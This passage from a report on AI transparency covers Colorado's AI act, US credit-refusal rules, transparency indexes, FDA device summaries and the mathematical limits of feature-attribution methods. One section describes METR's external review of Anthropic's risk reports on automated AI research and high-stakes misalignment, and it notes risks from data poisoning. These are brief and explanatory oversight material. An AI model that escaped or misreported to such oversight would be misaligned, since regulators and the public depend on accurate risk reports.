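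The lender must also tell her how to request more. On request, she can learn the system's name and version number, its developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used. The lender may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so. She can also ask for her own data and correct factual mistakes, but she can't demand that the lender correct a score or prediction. If she lived in Colorado, the electrician could therefore get most of the record she needed to challenge the refusal.

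The applicant can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the principal factors behind the output. Colorado's legislators thus ensured that the reviewer gets the reasons for a decision, but they no longer require the lender to give them to the applicant. This could be a sensible way to prevent overreliance if reviewers with this information catch more errors, but the act does not require anyone to check whether they do.

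Developers have a documentation duty similar to the one in Article 13. They must give deployers a statement of intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and review. They must also report important updates and keep their records for three years. These documents resemble a short model card, except that the act doesn't require error rates. Much of medicine is outside the act, which exempts devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration and most decisions by health-care providers.

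Many details depend on rules that the state attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) took early comments until 13 July and filed a draft on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft includes detailed standards for what a disclosure must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. These standards could restore some of the detail that the legislature removed. The act does not make its start date conditional on the attorney general finishing in time, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

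A lawsuit could also delay enforcement. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for now. Davis Wright Tremaine explained in May 2026 that the court's order also covers any replacement law. The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, so the pause could last past the start date. Once the pause ends, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and applicants cannot sue under it.

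### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, another federal law also entitles the applicant to know which agency supplied it and to dispute mistakes. The CFPB's model letter, which gives four reasons, is meant for such cases.

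The official commentary on Regulation B requires that a lender's reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as with the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so the applicant gets much less information than the counterfactual the European judges had in mind would provide.

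Even with a simple points table, more than one set of reasons for a refusal can be accurate. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 190 points and an applicant scores 140. The commentary allows the lender to choose either the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
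|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 15 |
| Time at address | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Existing debts | 50 | 57 | 7 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 140 | 192 | 52 | 200 | 60 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name income and recent inquiries by the first method, and time at address and income by the second. Both letters are lawful and describe the calculation correctly, but an applicant who received the first would not learn from it that her recent move had lowered her score. In a more complicated model, the factors have no separate points to compare, so the lender needs a feature attribution method to divide up the score, and the choice of method can matter even more.

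Colorado lets lenders send a single notice if the federal letter also meets the state's requirements. The letter could do this, for instance, by briefly stating that an automated system influenced the decision and explaining how to ask for more information. Borrowers in Colorado will still get the principal reasons for a decision because federal law requires them, but rejected tenants and job applicants may not.

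### Driverless vehicles

By contrast, the UN rules on automated driving of 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to have a safety case like the one for the hospital shuttle, a safety management system and in-service monitoring. Manufacturers do not have to explain any particular manoeuvre to a passenger or a pedestrian.

There are good reasons for the difference. A rejected borrower can still get the loan if someone corrects a mistake, whereas an explanation of why a car failed to brake comes too late to protect the person the car hit. A car also makes too many decisions for anyone to review individually. Evidence about how often it fails is therefore more useful than explanations of individual decisions. After a crash, investigators can check the data recorder.

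None of the laws above obliges a lender to tell credit applicants how often its system wrongly refuses reliable borrowers. The UN rules, by contrast, address whether a vehicle is safe on average, which does not answer a cyclist's complaint about one dangerous pass. The EU AI Act does little to fill this gap, because most of it does not apply directly to vehicles and some other products. Legislators plan to write similar requirements into the separate laws for those products.

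### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Regulation B comes closest to requiring faithful explanations. A lender must give its actual reasons, even if false ones would sound more sensible. In the EU, the 2025 judgment in CK's case has a similar effect for fully automated decisions, because a company must explain what it "actually applied". Article 86 has no such wording. An invented explanation could be clear, and an applicant might well find it meaningful, although a court that followed the CK judgment would probably reject it. Colorado's 30-day notice does not have to include reasons, so the question of faithfulness hardly arises there. None of these texts sets out a test for faithfulness.

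A regulator with access to the model and the applicants' data could test whether a lender's stated reasons are true. Suppose it picks 200 refusals in which the lender named low income as the main reason. It raises each applicant's income to the average among approved applicants, leaves the other inputs alone, and runs the same version of the model again. If the score hardly changes in 150 cases, the lender probably gave a false reason in most of those letters. If the scores rise, the regulator should change the other factors in turn, because income may have mattered without being the main reason. This test can miss inputs that count only in combination. Researchers have also proved mathematically that there are things certain explanation methods cannot show.

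The Austrian expert's list of scores would allow a rougher check without access to the model. If Dun & Bradstreet had given each factor equal weight, two people who each differed from CK on only one factor, and by the same amount, should have differed from her by the same number of points, even if the factors were different. A few such pairs would be enough to expose a false claim of equal weighting.

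Both checks need good records. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in CK's case more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour. By then, both the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs and Colorado's three-year minimum for keeping records would have run out. Colorado deployers must keep whatever records they need to show that they complied, but the act only suggests that these may include the version of the system, which a regulator would need to repeat the calculation.

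A decision is even harder to check when a person, such as a loan officer, made it using a score as advice. A regulator can rerun the model but can't reproduce the officer's reasoning, and the officer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

Regulators also need access and staff. The European Union's Omnibus lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them, and lets it bring in outside experts. But these powers mainly cover systems from companies that also make the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities normally oversee a lender's scoring model, and they can demand the technical documentation and, in some circumstances, the source code. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new act's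 first budget year, 2026–27, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

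## Audits of what developers publish

Regulators have so few staff that they can check only a small share of the documents the law now requires. Outside researchers do much of the checking of public documents instead. They usually list what a developer ought to disclose and count how many of those items they can find, which measures how complete the documents are. Checking whether the documents are accurate requires access to the evidence behind them, and finding out whether they improve decisions requires testing the people who read them.

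### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known audit covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build products on. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Of these questions, 34 concern what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself and its tests; and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more.

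The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Most of the fall came from a change in which companies the team scored. Nine companies appear in both years, and their average fell by only five to six points, to 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, gives the scores of the four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. These four companies lowered the 2025 average by another 8.5 points. The average fell by the remaining three points or so because companies that did well in 2024 were absent in 2025.

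Even the drop of five to six points probably overstates the loss of openness, because the questions became harder. Only nine stayed the same, while the team adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few questions became easier, because a company can now score by naming a supplier that holds the missing information. On balance, no more than about a third of the 17-point fall seems to reflect less openness.

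Changes in score also varied widely between companies. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Some of the losses are unrelated to the new questions. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power. In 2025, neither company gave this information for its newer model.

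A score also depends on how much a company helps. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report on themselves, but in 2025 only 30% did. The team wrote reports for six of the others, including Mistral, and these scored about half as much on average. Companies raised their scores by almost ten points on average after seeing the drafts. For the six companies without reports of their own, an AI search tool found relevant information that people had missed on 13 questions per company, so a zero can mean that a company published something nobody found.

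For a reader who wants to know how far to trust a model, some of the answers matter more than the total.

| Published information | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| A list of the risks the company considered | 9 |
| A list of safeguards built into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
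| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

The last row gives reason to doubt the first, because a model that has already seen the test questions may score well without being able to answer new ones. A reader who takes the published results at face value may therefore trust the model too much. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish ability tests because good results attract customers, while risk results could be used against them in court.

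### AI agents

Documents about agents contain even less information. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries. Only four agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself, and all four were among the 13 most autonomous.

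The team used public sources and emails from developers, and did not test the agents. It wrote "none found" where it found nothing, and "none" only where it could confirm that something did not exist. Unpublished safety tests are very unlikely to explain all 135 blanks, but they may well explain some.

The team also ignored documents about an agent's underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and a firm that builds on one of these could point customers to the model's system card, but that would leave out much of the risk. If a chatbot writes harmful code, somebody has to run it before it does harm, whereas an agent with access to a computer can run the code itself. The agent's safety depends on which tools it can use and when it must ask for approval, and the model's developer may know neither.

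### Model cards on Hugging Face

Smaller developers mostly publish on Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 of its model cards in 2024. *AI Transparency Atlas* followed their approach in December 2025 but examined 100 cards more closely, grading each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's structure, its computing needs and the measures used to test it. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability.

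The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage. Even popular models often lack a thorough card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found that 993 of the thousand most popular models on the site had a card, but only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code.

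*AI Transparency Atlas* also shows how much a score depends on who designs it. The study had three language models read public documents about 50 AI models and vote on how complete they were, at a total cost of less than $3. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, although it had tied for last place in the Transparency Index with 14 out of 100. One reason may be that xAI documented its later models better, since Wan and colleagues had scored Grok 3 for the index and the Atlas reviewed documents for Grok 4.1. The two also weight topics differently. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks for safety tests and severe risks, and 5% for hardware, software and energy use. The index gives every question equal weight, and more than a third of its questions concern data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

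### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical AI have to convince a regulator before they can sell their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it clears. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six topics, including fairness, robustness and explainability. A bare mention of a topic did not count. For explainability, a summary had to describe something like a heat map of the scan.

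The audit reports that 24.7% of summaries had no evidence on any topic, but that figure covers only the 519 left after it excluded 586 of the 1,105 for lack of relevant evidence. With the excluded summaries counted, 714 of the 1,105, or 65%, had none. Evidence of explainability appeared in 18 summaries, which is 3.5% of the 519 and 1.6% of all 1,105.

Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability, which includes how doctors work with a device, fell from 36% to 16%. Manufacturers who addressed usability often cited a general engineering standard, and fewer described how clinicians interacted with the AI or whether they trusted it. The summaries are therefore a poor source on whether doctors follow a device when it is right.

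Many summaries also leave out how often the device is wrong. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Without that information, a doctor whose patients differ from the test group cannot tell from the summary whether the results apply to them.

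The manufacturers may still have run the tests and sent the results to the FDA, which saw more than it published. Salih and colleagues make the same point, and add that public trust could suffer whether the manufacturers skipped the tests or the results went unpublished. Results that only the regulator has seen are of little use to a hospital choosing between two devices.

### Hiring software in New York City

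A missing document is even harder to interpret when the organisation that should publish it can decide whether the law applies. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must post the results and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit results for 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13.

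The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers have considerable freedom to decide whether their own tool does so. The students could not tell whether an employer that posted nothing used no such tool, had decided that its tool fell outside the law, or was ignoring the law. With a register of all employers that use hiring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, an auditor would at least know which employers to check.

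### Whether the documents are accurate

A detailed document that was wrong would get full marks in all these counts. To check accuracy, an outsider usually needs information that the developer has not published, and few developers give outsiders access to it. Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compare some of Anthropic's public statements with internal evidence.

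Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an assessment of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, for which Anthropic has set an early warning threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

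The public sentence was true on Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3, and nothing in it suggested that the company might already have passed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed its warning threshold. A regulator who relied on the public wording could have overestimated how much time was left.

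In a May review, METR (2026) had also found fault with Anthropic's previous report, judging that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about the risk from automated research. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used AI models, and METR objected to the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence, such as internal tests, was not public, so without METR readers would have had only the company's summary of it.

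METR's own publications have a similar weakness. Alongside the November review, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it saw a large amount of confidential data. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

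The public therefore has to do what Jacovi and Miller say non-experts do, which is to rely on an expert's verdict and judge the expert instead. Knowing the terms of the expert's access helps with this. In their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, although it removed nothing and asked only for small changes. A veto makes even an uncensored review less reassuring, because readers would probably never hear of a review that the company had blocked.

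Model cards may become less accurate because software is starting to write them. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from their papers and files. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had a mistake in one section. The 48 models were unusually well documented, and the quality of the new cards depended heavily on whether there was a paper to draw on, so the method may do worse on obscure models. If complete cards become this easy to produce, auditors who count filled-in sections will learn less about how carefully a developer tested its model.

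### Safety washing and the reasons for withholding

Some critics accuse AI companies of "safety washing", or publishing long documents to look responsible while withholding whatever might embarrass them. Lui and Wang (2026) make a related argument about medical devices in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*. They suggest that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give patients or hospitals few ways to assess the device. They call this "performative transparency" and present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

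Companies give reasons for withholding information. Google told the Transparency Index team that details of its training data could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material in it. It also argued that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with facts about the model's design. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive position. It defended its redactions of METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

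These reasons are strongest for the ingredients of a model, because a competitor who knew exactly how a company had trained its best model could save a great deal of time and money. IBM disclosed all of this, including an estimated cost of $10 million for its model, but IBM has less to lose. Its customers are businesses that want to know what they are buying. The companies thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about how much they use.

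The same reasons for secrecy are much weaker when applied to test results. Rivals seem unlikely to benefit from learning how often a safeguard fails, or how many test questions were in the training data. Attackers might benefit from knowing a safeguard's precise weak points, but a company could publish the failure rate and leave out the successful attacks. Companies already make a similar distinction when they describe how they protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 in the index do this, including Google and Anthropic, and Wan and colleagues think they can do so with little or no loss of security.

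The charge of safety washing does not fit everything that companies publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He found a lot of new information in it, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose, though he adds that this assumes it did not leave out the worst. A company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to have published such material or given METR the private version to criticise.

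Confidential review by an outsider seems a reasonable compromise for information that really is sensitive. The Court of Justice took this approach to trade secrets in CK's case. But a court can order a company to disclose the secret to the applicant, while METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

### Whether readers decide better

Very few experiments have tested whether people make better decisions after reading a model card, datasheet or similar label. Audits don't measure this, since they cover only what the documents contain.

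*Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Karen Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment in which 23 participants thought aloud while trying to solve a problem using a dataset chosen for its ethical flaws. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. They consulted it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. This is encouraging for Gebru and colleagues' original aim of preventing unsuitable uses. But noticing a flaw does not guarantee a better decision, and the participants were judging a dataset, not deciding whether to accept a system's output.

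The loan model's card gives an idea of the most such a document could achieve. Half of the model's 1,100 refusals in the lender's test were mistakes, so a loan officer who upheld every refusal would be right half the time. Using the card's figures alone, the officer could at most treat each type of applicant differently. Most of the 250 refusals of self-employed people were mistakes, so the officer would overturn all of those and uphold the rest.

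| Type of applicant | Refusals | Officer's decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | Uphold | 440 |
| Self-employed | 250 | Overturn | 170 |
| Retired | 50 | Uphold | 30 |
| Total | 1,100 | | 640 |

The officer would now be right 58% of the time instead of 50%. The lender might not like the result, because 80 of the 250 self-employed borrowers would default. An officer who read the card, became more suspicious of the model and overturned refusals at random would do no better than before. To get beyond 58%, the officer would have to look at the individual applications, perhaps with an explanation of why the model refused each one.

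## Mathematical limits of methods that explain a decision

When a loan officer asks why a model refused an applicant, the explanation usually comes from one of a few standard post-hoc algorithms. Most of these algorithms produce a list of inputs with a number beside each. The lists look alike, but the numbers mean different things depending on the algorithm, and researchers have proved that some conclusions people routinely draw from them do not follow.

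### Four explanations of one refusal

A hypothetical lender uses a model with only two inputs, income (i, in tens of thousands of pounds) and years at the current address (a). The score is f = 20i + 4ia, and the pass mark is 98. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has lived at her address for two years scores 84, so the lender refuses her. The formula is simple enough to understand without an explanation method, so readers can check each method's output against it. Below, x stands for all of an applicant's inputs, xⱼ for the jth input, and f(x) for the model's output.

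LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model with a simple weighted sum that holds only near this applicant. The program makes many copies of her application with small random changes, runs the model on each copy, and looks for the weights that best reproduce the results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write this as choosing the weights β that minimise

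average of (β·x′ − f(x′))² + λ‖β‖²

Here x′ is an altered copy, β·x′ is the weighted sum of its inputs, and f(x′) is the model's output for it, so the first term measures the error of the approximation. ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises large weights. An extra input that always equals 1 provides a constant term. If the random changes are symmetrical and λ is tiny, LIME gives the applicant about 28 points for each extra £10,000 and 12 points for each extra year. These are the slopes of the formula at her position, 20 + 4 × 2 = 28 and 4 × 3 = 12.

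SHAP starts from a comparison instead. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The user first chooses a baseline, which may be one typical applicant or a whole set of past applicants. For any set S of inputs, v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. The attribution of input j is

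φⱼ = sum over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input j. Here p is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The second bracket is the change in output when input j switches from its baseline value to the applicant's value. The first bracket weights each change so that φⱼ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could switch.

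The baseline is a typical applicant with an income of £40,000 and five years at the same address, who scores 160. Changing income first to the actual applicant's value lowers the score by 40, from 160 to 120. Changing it after the address lowers the score by 28, from 112 to 84. The average drop is 34, so the attribution of income is −34. The same steps give −42 for time at address. The two attributions add up to −76, the whole gap between 160 and 84. With 20 inputs, there are more than half a million sets to consider for each input, so programs normally use a random sample.

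Integrated Gradients uses a baseline too, but changes all the inputs gradually and at the same time. The attribution of input j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

where b is the baseline, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant, and ∂f/∂xⱼ is the slope of the output as input j changes. The integral is the average slope along the straight path between the two. For income the slope falls steadily from 40 to 28, which averages 34, and the applicant is one unit below the baseline, so the attribution is −34. For time at address the average slope is 14 and she is three years below, which gives −42. The agreement with SHAP comes from the simplicity of the formula, and in more complicated models the two can differ. Integrated Gradients also needs a model with usable slopes, which rules out decision trees because their output changes in jumps.

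A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change v that reverses the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

where c is the decision and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. The applicant would have passed with £5,000 more income, or after 14 more months at her address. If £10,000 counts as much as one year, the smallest change of all is a mixture, about £4,100 and ten weeks. Someone has to choose that exchange rate, and a different choice gives a different answer. With a large model the program can't try every change, so it follows search rules that may stop at a bigger change than necessary.

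| Method | Income | Time at address | What the entries mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +28 | +12 | Points gained per extra £10,000 or extra year |
| SHAP | −34 | −42 | Points compared with the typical applicant |
| Integrated Gradients | −34 | −42 | Points compared with the typical applicant |
| Counterfactual search | £5,000 more | 14 months more | Either change alone reaches the pass mark |

Income gets the larger number under LIME but time at address does under SHAP, though both calculations are correct. The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who only just passed, with an income of £35,000 and two years at their address, SHAP gives −14 for income and 0 for time at address. Regulation B leaves American lenders a similar choice of comparison group.

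### Whether raising an input raises the output

A negative number beside an applicant's income doesn't reliably mean that earning more would help, although she will probably read it that way and would be right in the example. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference is unreliable for every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have.

The first property, completeness, requires the attributions of all the inputs to add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, as −34 and −42 added up to −76. The second, linearity, applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Each input must then get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Both seem like basic requirements, and researchers have often recommended methods because the methods satisfy such rules.

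A lender might score applicants with a one-input model, f(x) = x(2 − x), where x is the applicant's existing debt in tens of thousands of pounds and the baseline is 0. A moderate debt raises the score because it shows experience with credit, and a large one lowers it. Because the model has only one input, every attribution method that satisfies completeness gives debt an attribution of f(x) − f(0).

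For someone who owes £20,000, x is 2 and f(2) = 0, so the attribution is 0, which seems to suggest that the debt made no difference. But the slope, 2 − 2x, is −2 at this point, so borrowing more would lower the score and repaying £10,000 would raise it to its maximum. At £15,000 the slope is −1, so more debt would also lower the score, although the attribution of +0.75 looks like a reason to borrow more.

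A person needs to know the formula, not just the attribution, to correct for this, because other formulas give the same number and behave in the opposite way.

| Model | Input | Attribution | Slope at that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(2 − x) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| x(x − 2) | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| x(2 − x) | 1.5 | +0.75 | −1 |
| x/2 | 1.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

The theorem generalises the table. A user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as input j increases within some distance δ of the applicant's value, and applies any rule at all that turns attributions into a verdict. Let specificity be the rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst, and sensitivity its success rate on the falling model it handles worst. Then for any complete and linear method

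specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin is right 50% of the time for both rising and falling models, which already reaches this limit. A rule that recognised every falling model at least 90% of the time would recognise some rising model at most 10% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by fixing the model's behaviour near the applicant and extending it with straight lines outside that region. Changing the slopes of these lines changes the model's output at the baseline, which lets them give the attribution any value they like. They can therefore build one model that rises near the applicant and one that falls there, both with the same attribution, so no rule based only on attributions can tell them apart. The same construction also shows that two models that behave identically near an applicant can have completely different attributions.

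The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value, that some of the baseline lies outside the region of interest, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to include the ones in the proof. Moderately large neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models attributions do reveal the direction. Extra knowledge about the model can also help. For example, if a lender trains the model so that the score never falls when income rises, the applicant learns the direction from that guarantee and not from the attribution.

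The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on a family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, and the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

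The same mistake appears in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials which concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. As the debt example shows, a Shapley value of zero does not justify that conclusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and then testing it by running the model, as in the earlier example of a regulator who raised refused applicants' incomes and ran the model again. If each random query has a chance q of exposing an effect, then n queries expose it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so with q at 20%, eleven queries are enough more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. By their estimate, checking whether a small change to ten pixels matters takes about 20,000 queries. A regulator with access to the model can run that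 many, but an applicant normally has no such access.

### When an explanation carries information

Direct queries answer one question at a time. A weaker standard would require only that an explanation reveal something about how the model treats other cases. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) worked out when explanations meet this standard, revising a result from 2025.

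One test of whether an explanation is informative starts with all the models that a user considers possible. The user rules out the models that would have given the applicant a different score, then those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the second step narrows down how the model might score other applicants. More exactly, for a random sample of other applicants, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that was still possible after the first step.

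If the user knows that the model is linear, the slopes at one point determine the whole model. But if the line has small wiggles, too small to affect any practical prediction, the slope at a single point can be anything, so the user learns nothing from it about other applicants. Günther and colleagues found the same division between simple and complicated models for every method they studied. One of these methods, anchors, gives a rule such as "applicants with under £35,000 and under three years at their address are refused", along with the share of cases in which the rule holds.

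| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Any smooth function | Slopes are limited and change only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The model is a decision tree of any depth |
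| Some counterfactual | A deep tree or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a limit, or the score changes gradually and the counterfactual's score is given |
| The closest counterfactual | – | The model is a tree or a continuous function |

The closest counterfactual is so informative because it guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision. Practical search programs don't give that guarantee, so their results belong in the row above. Pooling letters from any number of applicants doesn't make the uninformative cases informative either, because a sufficiently flexible model can fit every letter and still make any decision in cases the letters don't cover.

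Another weakness of SHAP is that it combines one person's input values with another's, which can produce an impossible person, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's output for that person never affects a real applicant, but SHAP still uses it to calculate the attribution. Günther and colleagues give an example with two inputs that are always equal in real data, in which SHAP gives no information about how the model treats real cases.

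These results apply a strict standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it lets the user rule out some models with certainty. A loan officer might reasonably assume that the output of the lender's model doesn't jump wildly all the time, but Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to later work. They also think explanations remain useful for finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. However, an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very few possibilities, so an informative explanation may not be useful.

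In practice, an explanation should therefore come with a guarantee. Suppose the letter to the first applicant says that she would have scored 112 with an income of £40,000, against a pass mark of 98. She can't tell from this what would happen with an income of £38,000. If the lender adds that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than 2.8 points, she can work out that any income from £35,000 to £45,000 would have been enough if nothing else changed.

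### Four goals that conflict

A lender might hope to avoid all this with a better method that captures everything the model does. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved in May that this hope has limits whatever form the explanation takes. Four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. Since nobody has an agreed measure of interpretability, they use length instead, on the grounds that people cannot absorb an extremely long explanation. Their inequality is

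E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

E means an average over inputs X and their correct outputs Y. Q(Y|X) is the probability the AI assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. e is the explanation for input X, |e| is its length in characters, and L is the number of bits needed to store a character. C(Y|X) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces Y from X, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI.

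The proof uses data compression. If an explanation is completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, a computer can reconstruct the AI's output probabilities from it. Those probabilities allow a short code for the correct answer, and the better the AI, the shorter the code. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces the answer, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

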